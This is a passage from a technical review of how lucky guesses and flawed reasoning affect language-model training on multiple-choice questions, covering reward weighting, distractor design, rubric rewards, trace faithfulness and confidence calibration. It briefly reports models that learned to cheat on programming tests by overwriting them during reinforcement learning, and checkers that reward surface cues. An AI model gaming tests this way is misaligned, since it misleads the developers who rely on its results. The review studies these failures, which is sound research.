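In fine-tuning, the developer decides how often each trace appears. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm sets the weights, and GRPO gives the most weight to a right answer that is the only one in its group. Schumann and Riezler used Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They multiplied its scores by solvability, so that right answers to questions the model probably can't solve count for less. The table gives the score of a single right trace on a five-option question under each method. Only the comparison within a column matters, because the overall scale is arbitrary.

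| Right answers out of 32 | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Dr. GRPO times solvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.57 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 2.08 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 28 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

A lone right trace has a high score, but sixteen right traces for the same question outweigh it even without the correction. Their combined score is 16 under GRPO, about three times the lone trace's score, and 8 under Dr. GRPO, about eight times. Lone right traces therefore do the most damage when the training set contains many questions that the model can hardly ever answer.

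Weighting by solvability removes nearly all the weight of a lone right answer in 32 attempts, but a model that guesses blindly would rarely get only one right. It would get about six, and six right answers keep half their weight. More sampling doesn't fix this, because a blind guesser's true success rate is exactly the threshold that defines solvability. The method is therefore better at suppressing questions where a distractor misleads the model than questions where the model guesses blindly.

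Schumann and Riezler trained Llama 3 1B on AQuA with and without this weighting, using three seeds.

| Dataset | Process accuracy: before | Dr. GRPO | With solvability | Answer accuracy: before | Dr. GRPO | With solvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 47.0% | 63.7% | 65.0% | 41.9% | 58.9% | 59.5% |
| MATH | 45.7% | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.1% | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| GSM8K | 66.0% | 71.2% | 73.5% | 55.6% | 77.4% | 78.2% |

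Solvability weighting produced small improvements in process accuracy on all three datasets, most clearly on MATH, but hardly changed answer accuracy. Aya 8B, a model that also takes images, showed a similar pattern when guessing the region or year of a photograph. The weighting raised its process accuracy from 50.2% to 55.2% on regions and from 52.7% to 57.5% on years, and its answer accuracy by less than one point.

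The weighting also made the model's answers less varied. The model trained with solvability was less likely to answer a question correctly at least once in four attempts. Some of the variety it lost may have come from guessing.

Ordinary Dr. GRPO improved reasoning much more on AQuA than on MATH. On AQuA, process accuracy rose by almost 17 points, which supports Wen and colleagues' view that rewarding right answers implicitly promotes sound reasoning. On MATH, process accuracy rose by less than one point, although answer accuracy rose by 17. The knowledge-or-guess formula would imply that the lucky share of right answers on MATH had halved, from 41% to 20%, yet the judge still rejected more than half of the right-answer traces. If the judge's sample of 200 questions is representative, the model gave right answers with unsound reasoning on about 34% of all attempts after training, up from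 24% before.

### Which errors wash out

A lucky trace earns a reward it shouldn't, and researchers have studied this kind of mistake in many other checkers. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. Errors are random if all traces that deserve a reward are equally likely to be misjudged, and so are all traces that don't. They are systematic if they also depend on some other feature of the trace, such as a particular word. A model may learn to produce that feature.

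Random errors mostly slow training down. Suppose a checker wrongly rewards a fraction ρ₊ of bad traces and wrongly rejects a fraction ρ₋ of good ones. The average difference in reward between good and bad traces is then

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

instead of 1. If a good trace means one with sound reasoning, J is the same quantity as α − β in Wen and colleagues' theorem. When 5% of sound traces end in the wrong letter and unsound traces guess blindly, J is 0.85 with ten options, 0.70 with four and 0.45 with two. The model still learns in the right direction, because rewards for unrelated bad traces push it in different directions and mostly cancel out over many questions.

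Some models still train well when many rewards are randomly wrong. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on a set of MATH problems fell only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. Reversing the rewards of individual traces is closer to what guessing does, and Plesner and colleagues found that doing this to 10% of traces lowered scores by between 3.0 and 4.7 points.

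Systematic errors can be much worse. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic tasks with checkers that wrongly accepted answers containing a chosen feature. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy after training was 85.6% with a correct checker and 0.6% with one that accepted any answer containing the word "python". With a checker that accepted answers opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't learn to use a feature that the checker accepted only half the time. The effect depended on how much reward the feature earned compared with solving the task correctly, and on how often the model already produced it.

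Blind guesses are closer to random errors, because no letter is right more often than the others and practice can't improve them. A surface cue is more like the word "python". Suppose half of the traces on a set of questions follow a cue that is right 60% of the time, and the other half attempt a calculation that is right 40% of the time. The average reward is 0.5, so Dr. GRPO gives the cue traces an average score of +0.1 and the calculations −0.1, and training moves the model towards the cue. If the calculation were right 80% of the time, the scores would be reversed.

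Wen and colleagues' theorem still holds in this example, since the successful calculations have a positive average score and the unsound traces as a whole have a negative one. But the average for unsound traces is negative only because it includes the failed calculations. A model can attempt a calculation but can't ensure that its reasoning will be sound, and on hard questions an attempt may score lower on average than a guess based on the cue. Informed guesses are therefore probably more dangerous than blind ones, even when they make up a smaller share of the kept traces.

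Fine-tuning can also teach a model a shortcut that later training amplifies. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on traces, 1.2% of which cheated on a programming test by overwriting it. Two models began cheating heavily within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Overwriting a test is a more blatant shortcut than picking a plausible option, but the result suggests that even a small share of bad traces can matter.

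Better accuracy after training doesn't prove that the rewarded traces were good. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the language model OLMo 2, saved at different points in its development, with rewards decided by coin tosses. Both versions trained on the same responses to newly generated arithmetic problems, with the same rewards. When the later version had written the responses, it gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, compared with 2.9 for the earlier version. When the earlier version had written them, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. In the luckiest run, the later version's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80%. Mao and colleagues attribute the gains to abilities the model already has but doesn't fully use. To find out whether lucky traces did harm, a developer should therefore check the reasoning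 as well as the accuracy, and compare the results with a run on random rewards.

### More options or better ones

Guo and colleagues tested whether more options or more tempting distractors would help, using Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek V3.1 judged a sample of responses, and people checked its verdicts. The share of responses that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning fell from 24.1% with two options to 9.5% with ten. If every flawed response had ended in a blind guess, the rate should have fallen to about 4.8%. The excess probably comes from a systematic preference for the right option, which their formula includes and extra options don't necessarily remove.

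Those rates appear to be fractions of all responses, including wrong ones, so they understate the unsound share of kept traces. Guo and colleagues don't report accuracy on the same sample. If the models were right 75% of the time with two options and 50% with ten, 32% and 19% of the kept traces would be unsound.

The number of answer options had a less simple effect on training. Guo and colleagues made versions of MMLU-Pro questions with two, four, six, eight and ten options, trained a copy of each model on each version, and tested every copy on all five versions.

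| Trained on | Llama 3.1 8B: two-option test | Ten-option test | Qwen2-7B: two-option test | Ten-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 80.3% | 52.4% | 77.6% | 46.7% |
| Ten options | 77.0% | 58.6% | 68.7% | 50.1% |

Each model did better on the format it had trained on. Training on two options gave better results on the two-option test, whereas worse results on both tests would be expected if blind luck were the main problem. Part of the loss on ten options came from both models choosing A and B too often after two-option training, even when the right answers were spread evenly over ten letters. Averaged over the five tests, ten-option training was slightly worse than six-option training for both models. A random mixture of formats did about as well as the best single format, so it is a sensible default when the developer doesn't know how people will test the model.

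The quality of the distractors used in training affected test scores even when the chance of guessing correctly stayed the same. Guo and colleagues reduced each question to two options, so a blind guess had a 50% chance of being right. They sampled eight answers per question and kept either the distractor that attracted the most wrong answers, the one that attracted the fewest, or a random one. On test questions with ten options, Qwen2-7B scored 47.0% after training with the strongest distractors, 46.7% with random ones and 39.9% with the weakest. Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.2%, 52.4% and 49.4%, in the same order.

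Avoiding weak distractors therefore helped much more than seeking out the strongest. With weak ones, the models soon got every sampled answer right on many questions, and their responses became shorter, perhaps because they had learned to skip the reasoning. But a model also learns nothing from a question when all its sampled answers are right, because they all get a score of zero. The experiment doesn't show how much of the harm from weak distractors came from bad rewards and how much from questions that gave no training signal.

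Guo and colleagues then automated the search for better distractors. A language model proposes new wrong options, and the model in training answers the question several times. The procedure keeps new options that the model sometimes picks, and once it has enough, it replaces the weakest whenever the model picks a new one more often. After seven rounds, it selects the version of the question with the most effective distractors, breaking ties by the lowest success rate. On MedQA, this reduced the rate of right answers with flawed reasoning from 26.0% to 11.0%, again as a fraction of all responses. The search took about an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training, and the model in training could write its own distractors about as well as much larger models.

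A search for distractors that tempt the model sometimes produces options that are actually correct. Among 5,000 questions, 222 received at least one proposed distractor that meant the same as the answer, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1". A checking model caught these, but it was instructed to object only when two options were completely identical in meaning. It could miss a distractor that differs in meaning from the answer but is also correct, and a model that chose this option would lose its reward for a correct answer.

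The measure of how tempting a distractor is may also be noisy. Guo and colleagues print one example in full, a question about a heart murmur that the model had always answered correctly. After two filling rounds and two replacements, the question has the same distractors it started with, word for word, but they are now counted as effective. With only a few samples per question, the same distractor can seem ineffective in one round and effective in another.

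### Training without the options

Some developers discard multiple-choice questions or turn them into open-ended ones. Guo and colleagues compared their own method with three ways of converting MedQA questions. The table gives average accuracy over five medical tests.

| Training data | Qwen2-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original questions | 40.89% | 49.45% |
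| Options removed from every question | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Questions rewritten as open ones by a model | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| Options kept, distractors improved | 42.62% | 51.90% |

Compared with the original questions, conversion didn't help Qwen2-7B and raised Llama's average by 1 to 1.5 points. Improved distractors gave both models their highest average, but four of the five tests are multiple choice, which favors multiple-choice training. On PubMedQA, which asks for short answers, Llama scored 1.2 points higher with the best converted set than with the improved distractors, while Qwen scored 1.1 points lower.

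The size of the advantage over the original questions is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with three seeds and report average scores for Qwen2-7B of 39.33% after training on the original questions and 42.55% after training with improved distractors. But 39.33% is almost exactly the model's score before training, whereas their main results give 40.89% after training on the original questions. Llama's figures have the same discrepancy. If the repeat used the wrong baseline, the real advantage is closer to 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama than to the three points from the repeat. A further test on law questions gave an advantage of 2.7 points, but it had only about 100 questions, so this is a difference of about three answers.

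Conversion may have done poorly because open answers are harder to check. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. The checkers hardly ever accepted a wrong answer, so J in science would be between about 0.35 and 0.58. A four-option question with blind guessing and no slips has a J of 0.75, so it would give a clearer signal even with lucky guesses. This comparison slightly favors multiple choice, because at the same J, wrongly accepted answers do more harm than wrongly rejected ones. In a code-writing experiment by Rad and colleagues with J at 0.3, accuracy was 14.6% when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0% when most were wrong rejections.

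Removing the answer options also changes how a model reasons. In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 100,000 open mathematics questions and made a multiple-choice version of each by adding four generated wrong answers. They then trained one copy of the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model on each version. The model trained with options wrote concise answers that considered several approaches early. The one trained without them usually followed a single approach and checked it repeatedly, writing "wait" 8.8 times per answer, compared with 1.9 for the model trained with options. The format affected the style of reasoning far more than the subject did. Lee and colleagues don't claim that either style is better, and more checking doesn't necessarily make reasoning sounder.

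### Rewarding sound steps

On open-ended questions, a model can still recall an answer and write a bad argument for it. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied miracle steps, where a trace suddenly reaches the right result without a valid derivation. In one example, the model tries two pairs of functions that don't satisfy an equation, then writes down the correct pair without explanation and checks it for a single number.

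To find out where correct answers with unsound reasoning come from, Mang and colleagues had the model give only a final answer and examined its 64 most likely candidates. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of unsound reasoning. Many of the problems have answers that are very hard to guess, so they consider memorization a likely contributor. If the model recalled an answer, it was not right by luck, even though the reasoning it gave was unsound.

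Their remedy replaces the right/wrong reward with a score for the whole solution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a marking scheme for each problem, with criteria such as checking that a division is valid or proving a pattern instead of testing a few cases. It then scores sample solutions from 0 to 10, and a smaller model learns to reproduce those scores and provides the reward during training. Even the smaller model's highest score doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Among solutions with the right answer, 17.6% of those that received a 10 were unsound, compared with 98.2% of those that received a 0.

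Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each kind of reward and generated up to 1,024 solutions per problem. On the 2024 AIME competition, the share of problems with at least one right answer was 57.9% after ordinary training and 83.9% after training with marking schemes. When the reasoning also had to be sound, the shares were 26.7% and 62.6%. Across their tests, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and failures to check that an operation was valid fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions were longer and more detailed. The trade-off seems good, although a judge who counts any false step would see a smaller improvement.

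Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged whether solutions were sound in these tests, so the trained model might have learned what Gemini accepts rather than how to reason soundly. A human check found no sign that Gemini favored the trained model. But a problem passes if the judge accepts even one solution, so errors add up over many attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of unsound solutions, a problem with 100 unsound solutions that reach the right answer has a 63% chance of passing. The scores for sound reasoning are therefore probably too high for both models, but judging errors can't easily explain the large difference between them.

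It is less clear why the method works. The scores pass Gemini's knowledge to the trained model, and Mang and colleagues didn't test whether Gemini would have done equally well without marking schemes. They argue this would have cost too much, because scoring every step would take about 200 requests per problem instead of one.

### Comparing the remedies

The methods reduce different kinds of luck, so a developer could combine some of them. For example, better distractors make surface cues less useful, and solvability weighting then gives less weight to questions that have become too hard. The evidence ratings in the table are judgments based on these experiments.

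| Remedy | Kind of luck it reduces | Good data it loses | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on questions of middling difficulty | Lone right answers to questions the model can't solve | Rare sound solutions to hard questions | Low if the developer already samples many traces | Moderate: three datasets and five seeds, but difficulty could explain the result |
| Weight rewards by solvability | Right answers to questions on which the model is at or below chance | Discards nothing, but rare sound solutions count for little | Very low | Moderate: small, consistent gains in process accuracy for two models |
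| Add options | Blind guesses | Very little, if the new options are really wrong | Low | Good for reducing unsound right answers, weak for improving the trained model |
| Improve the distractors | Elimination and surface cues | Some questions that acquire a second right answer | Under 10% of total computing time | Moderate: gains for several models, but an inconsistent baseline and no audit of reasoning after training |
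| Convert to open answers | Blind guesses and elimination, but not recall | Questions that need their options, and right answers the checker rejects | Low to convert, higher to check well | Mixed: no gain for one model and a small gain for the other |
| Reward sound steps with marking schemes | Recalled answers and most other unsound reasoning | Valid solutions that the scoring model undervalues | High: needs a strong model and a trained scorer | Good in mathematics with typed answers, untested on multiple choice |

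## Effects on faithfulness and on confidence

Most training experiments measure whether a model's answers are right, and a few also check whether its reasoning is sound. But people also treat a trace as a record of how the model reached its answer, and take its wording as a sign of how likely the answer is to be right. Training on lucky traces could make a model's traces less reliable for both purposes, although little of the evidence is direct.

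### Sound, faithful and calibrated

A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, and even a trace with sound reasoning may not be faithful. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One trace isn't enough to measure calibration, but the confidence stated in it can still be clearly too high or too low for its reasoning.

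Each trace in this table gives the right answer to the coat question, so an outcome filter would keep all four.

| What the model does | Sound? | Faithful? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers that the answer is B, then writes a valid calculation | Yes | No | High, and reasonable if its memory is reliable |
| Writes "I can't work this out, so I will guess B" and puts its chance at 25% | No | Yes | Right for a blind guess |
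| Picks B blindly, then writes a confident but irrelevant explanation | No | No | Too high |
| Calculates the answer correctly, then writes that it is probably wrong | Yes | Yes | Too low |

A trace can be faithful even when its answer is an informed guess. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, models that saw only the options wrote traces that passed three standard checks. The models usually kept the same answer when they wrote out reasoning, GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the trace more than 90% of the time, and the traces mentioned cues that the researchers had planted, such as duplicate options. The paper treats this as soft evidence, because passing such checks doesn't prove that a trace is faithful.

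### Editing the reasoning

If an answer depends on the written reasoning, damaging the reasoning should sometimes change the answer. Xu and colleagues, whose option shuffle came up earlier, tested this on 14 models and four medical benchmarks. They cut traces short, deleted or reordered steps, replaced decisive words or inserted neutral filler. They removed the original answer and let the model continue from the edited text. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models changed by no more than 1.6 points. Nine of the models also answered without any written reasoning, and the median model scored 0.4 points higher that way.

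Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, so the audit also counted how often a shortened trace still led to the original answer. For nine of the eleven open models, at least one of three shortened traces did so on 64% to 93% of questions. The lower end of that range is weak evidence, because three independent random guesses among four options would match the original answer at least once 58% of the time.

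Xu and colleagues also edited the questions. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic" in one question, Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across the open models, 73% of edits to a patient's age or sex, a negation or the severity of a condition were not mentioned in the trace and did not change the answer. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. An outcome filter would therefore keep many traces that reason about a slightly different question from the one asked.

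The audit calls such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. This is a weaker claim than unfaithfulness, which would require the trace to misdescribe what did drive the answer. It is also different from luck, because the answer would stay the same after damage to the trace whether it came from a remembered fact or from a habit of choosing A, especially since the audit always took the model's most probable next word.

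An edit is more informative when it should lead to a particular new answer. Suppose a developer changes the intermediate price in the coat calculation from 100 to 105 euros, which would make the final price 84. If the model switches from B (80) to C (84), it was using the written working. If it stays with B, it may have chosen the answer beforehand or corrected the mistake.

### Cutting the trace short

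*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) tracks how a model's answer develops over the course of a trace. The researchers had five open models write full traces for multiple-choice questions and cut each trace at every tenth of its length. They gave each partial trace back to the model, made it answer immediately and recorded the probability of every option letter.

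Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, was 31% to 42% with no reasoning and 49% to 73% with the full trace. By the knowledge-or-guess formula, the share of right answers that were lucky fell from 45%–75% to 12%–35%. The formula assumes blind guessing, but the drop suggests that written reasoning replaces many lucky answers with ones the model worked out.

The content of the reasoning mattered. Full traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points across the models and both benchmarks. Random text of the same length changed it by −4 to +4 points, and a trace from another question changed it by −18 to +3. Shuffling the words of the original trace left a gain of at most 11 points.

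These results seem to conflict with the medical audit, but Xu and colleagues let the model keep reasoning after the damage, so it could replace what they had removed, while Ballon and colleagues made it answer at once. In a further experiment, they gave stronger models the first fifth of a weaker model's trace on GPQA questions where that partial trace led the weaker model to a wrong answer. The stronger models were right 21% to 34% of the time when they had to answer immediately and 43% to 68% when they could continue. Medical questions may also depend more on recall, which needs less written reasoning.

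The way an answer's probability changes over a trace may help a developer spot guesses. A remembered answer should have a high probability from the start, and a calculated one should become likely when the calculation reaches it. A blind guess should stay near 1/m until the model outputs a letter. But ruling out options also raises the probability gradually, whether or not the reasons for doing so are good. This may be why scores based on the timing of an answer did poorly at identifying sound traces in Schumann and Riezler's experiment. Formatting can also change the probability. Qwen3-8B often ended its traces with the LaTeX command for a boxed answer, which biased it towards A and lowered its accuracy in the last tenth of the trace.

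*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* used truncated traces to test how training changes a model's reliance on its reasoning. It measured causal importance as the average difference between the probability the model gives its final answer after part of the trace and the probability it gives after the whole trace. A score near zero means that the answer was already determined before the trace began. After reinforcement learning with rewards based on answers alone, Qwen2.5-3B scored lower on 19 of 40 tasks. On 17 tasks, a second model given the traces written after training was also less likely to reach the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together.

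On eight of the worst tasks, fine-tuning on 64 traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning raised causal importance from about 0.05 to 0.4, largely reversing the problem. Adding either measure to the reward also helped, without lowering accuracy. The study shows that rewarding only answers can make them depend less on the reasoning, but it does not show that luck is the cause, because it did not separate lucky rewards from deserved ones.

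### Guesses and fragile solutions

A model sometimes favors the right answer partway through a trace and then ends on a wrong one. One explanation is fragile correctness: the model had found a solution, but further reasoning led it away from that solution. Another is that the model was guessing and happened to be right at that moment.

In Ballon and colleagues' experiment, 7% to 11% of the GPQA answers were right with no reasoning and wrong after the full trace. Guessing alone could account for this. By the knowledge-or-guess formula, the models were right by luck on 19% to 23% of questions before they reasoned. After reasoning, they were wrong on 27% to 51% of questions. If the lucky first answers were as likely as the others to be wrong after reasoning, 5% to 12% of all answers would go from right to wrong.

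Rerunning the question from the beginning doesn't distinguish guesses from fragile solutions, because hard questions produce both. A better test is to keep the trace up to the point where the model favored the right answer and sample many continuations from there. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) measured something similar by cutting traces at several points, sampling four continuations from each, and counting how many different options the model chose.

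If only a quarter of the continuations end on the right one of four options, the model may be guessing, or it may have a valid method that it completes correctly a quarter of the time. The difference matters because sound solutions are valuable training material even when they are rare. Asking for a typed answer instead of a multiple-choice one would help to distinguish the two cases, since only the valid method should still succeed about as often.

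### Confidence in the answer is not confidence in knowing it

In the earlier example with four options, a model works out the answer in 20% of attempts (k = 0.2) and guesses blindly in the rest, so it is right 40% of the time overall. If a developer trains it to report its success rate, it will report 40%. That is perfectly calibrated as the chance that the answer is right, but it is double the chance that the model worked the answer out.

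If the model could tell its guesses from its solutions, it could do better by reporting 100% confidence when it had worked out the answer and 25% when it had guessed. Its average confidence would still be 40%, and it would still be calibrated, but a reader could tell which answers to trust. Calibration alone is therefore a weak test of whether a model recognizes its own guesses.

### How the filter removes doubt

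Suppose this model states its confidence in that ideal way. Of 100 traces, 20 state 100% confidence and 80 state 25%. The filter keeps all 20 of the fully confident traces and 20 of the others. The average stated confidence in the training set is then 62.5%, although the model was right only 40% of the time. If fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce this mixture without improving its accuracy, the model will become overconfident. The filter also removes every trace whose final answer is "I don't know", because that answer never matches the key.

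Real models express doubt much less consistently. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Its figures imply that about 17% of all answers contained a hedge, so keeping only the right answers would cut that share by about a third. Most guesses would pass the filter without a hedge, since even among wrong answers about three quarters had none. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) also found more expressions of uncertainty in wrong responses than in right ones, under both training methods it compared.

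The closest evidence about unsound traces comes from *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-4o labeled 15,282 traces from 15 models. One label recorded whether the model's confidence matched the strength of its reasoning. For text models, the two matched in 95.9% of sound traces but only 3.4% of traces that had a right answer and flawed reasoning. The paper calls the latter "lucky guesses", though they include any unsound trace with a right answer.

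The difference is so large that the labeling probably explains part of it. GPT-4o saw the correct answer and judged all the properties of a trace together, so a flaw in the reasoning could easily have influenced its judgment of confidence. People who checked 120 of the traces agreed with 95% of its decisions on six of the main labels, including the one for confidence. That label also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

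Removing doubt can lower accuracy too. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told models to solve problems without expressing uncertainty, then fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own traces that reached the right answer. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition fell from 80.0% to 43.3% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model, and four other models also got worse. The baseline is each model before fine-tuning, so some of the loss could come from fine-tuning itself. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) warns that suppressing doubt this way may also lead models to give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence more often.

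However, more doubt can also lower accuracy. When Nyandwi and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, its accuracy on a set of MATH problems fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. Asking it to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning and to adopt two other habits raised accuracy to 90.6%. A sentence such as "wait, that can't be right" is useful when it leads to a check, and a developer shouldn't expect the same benefit from adding doubt at every step.

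### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, abstaining is never the best choice for a model that thinks some answer might be right. A blind guess among four options, for example, earns 0.25 points on average. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found only one that could give any credit for admitting ignorance.

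Because of this incentive, reinforcement learning can teach a model to guess instead of abstaining. Suppose a model abstains in eight of 16 traces and guesses blindly in the other eight, getting two right. The average reward is 0.125, so under Dr. GRPO each abstention has an advantage of −0.125 and the guesses have an average advantage of +0.125, which shifts the model towards guessing.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t), which makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. They give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3. The table shows the average score for three kinds of answer to a four-option question, where abstaining earns 0.

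| Answer | Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1/3 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guess | 25% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| Guess between two options | 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Nearly certain solution | 90% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The penalty of 1/3 is a correction for guessing that examiners have long used. With it, a blind guess scores the same on average as a blank, but a guess made after ruling out some options still scores higher. Several Indian entrance exams and American mathematics competitions use or have used penalties for wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the SAT.

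A developer can also reward abstention directly. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns r and a wrong answer earns 0, answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds r, so r must be above 0.25 to discourage blind guesses among four options. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could greatly reduce wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. However, the model also stops attempting some questions it would have answered correctly.

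### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of making the model choose between answering and abstaining, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask it for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting that penalizes the gap between a forecast and the outcome. If the answer has probability c of being right, the average reward is highest when q = c. At that point it equals c², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

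For the model with k = 0.2 and four options, the rewards are as follows.

| Stated confidence | Average Brier penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Always 40% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 100% for solved answers, 25% for guesses | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The formula rewards a model for recognizing its guesses. A lucky guess stated with 25% confidence earns 0.44 and a solved answer stated with certainty earns 1, whereas an ordinary right/wrong reward gives both the same score. The formula doesn't discourage guessing, though, because a blind guess honestly reported at 25% confidence earns 0.06 on average, slightly more than the zero for a wrong answer stated with no confidence.

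Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages, after removing some of the passages. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Ordinary training gave an error of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0%, while the new reward gave an error of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%. A model that was right 63% of the time and always claimed certainty would also have an error of 0.37, so the ordinarily trained model had probably stopped varying its confidence from one answer to the next. On six other datasets, the error was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward.

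The method may be hard to reproduce. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with a similar reward for 437 steps. The model's average confidence stayed above 90%, although its accuracy was between 69% and 81%. They describe these runs as lightly tuned.

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) describes two ways that examiners mark confidence. In probability scoring, students give a confidence for every option, and in elimination scoring, they cross out options until they are unsure. Both reveal more about what a student knows than a penalty for wrong answers does. Probability scoring, for example, distinguishes a student who is guessing blindly and gives each of four options 25% from one who has partial knowledge and gives two options 50% each. Such schemes are rare,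 partly because they can make students anxious, but Balepur and colleagues think this is no reason to avoid them with language models.

### Confidence when the options move

Success rates on multiple-choice questions include lucky guesses, which is a problem for any method that uses those rates as confidence labels. To test whether this matters, Xi and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer 10,235 training questions from 40 knowledge subjects in MMLU 20 times each, with the options in a new random order each time. They then replaced the confidence stated in the traces and fine-tuned the base version of the model on 9,500 of them. They did not filter by answer, so wrong and doubtful traces stayed in the data.

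One version used the model's success rate on the question as the new confidence. The others used a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state just before the answer to predict whether the answer will be right. In those versions, the new confidence was either the probe's score for that trace or its average score for the question.

They tested the models on 1,502 other MMLU questions and on 1,000 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro. For each MMLU question, they put the correct option in each of the four positions and took five samples per order. In the table, ranking is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column is the standard deviation of stated confidence across option orders, after removing sampling noise.

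| Source of confidence | Calibration error, MMLU | Calibration error, MMLU-Pro | Ranking, MMLU | Change with order, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 0.085 | 0.127 | 0.729 | 0.018 |
| Original model, probe | 0.030 | 0.089 | 0.857 | 0.051 |
| Trained on success rates | 0.109 | 0.130 | 0.783 | 0.072 |
| Trained on probe scores for each trace | 0.023 | 0.058 | 0.854 | 0.036 |
| Trained on average probe scores | 0.023 | 0.057 | 0.856 | 0.035 |

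All the trained models answered about 84% of MMLU questions correctly, so they differed mainly in the confidence they stated. Training on probe scores produced about a fifth of the calibration error that training on success rates did. The smaller Ministral-3-8B showed the same pattern, with an error of 0.027 for probe scores and 0.113 for success rates. The original model's confidence hardly changed when the options changed position, but only because it was around 90% for almost every answer.

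Lucky guesses do not seem to explain why success rates were worse labels. Success rates from ten samples per question predicted accuracy on further samples much better than the probe did, with a typical error of 0.066 compared with 0.255. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can more easily learn a label that its internal state already encodes, although their evidence comes from other question-answering data.

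Grouping the MMLU questions by how the most common answer changed with the order shows how the models treated likely guesses.

| Source of confidence | Same right answer in every order | Answer changes with the order | Same wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 94% | 85% | 89% |
| Original model, probe | 91% | 57% | 67% |
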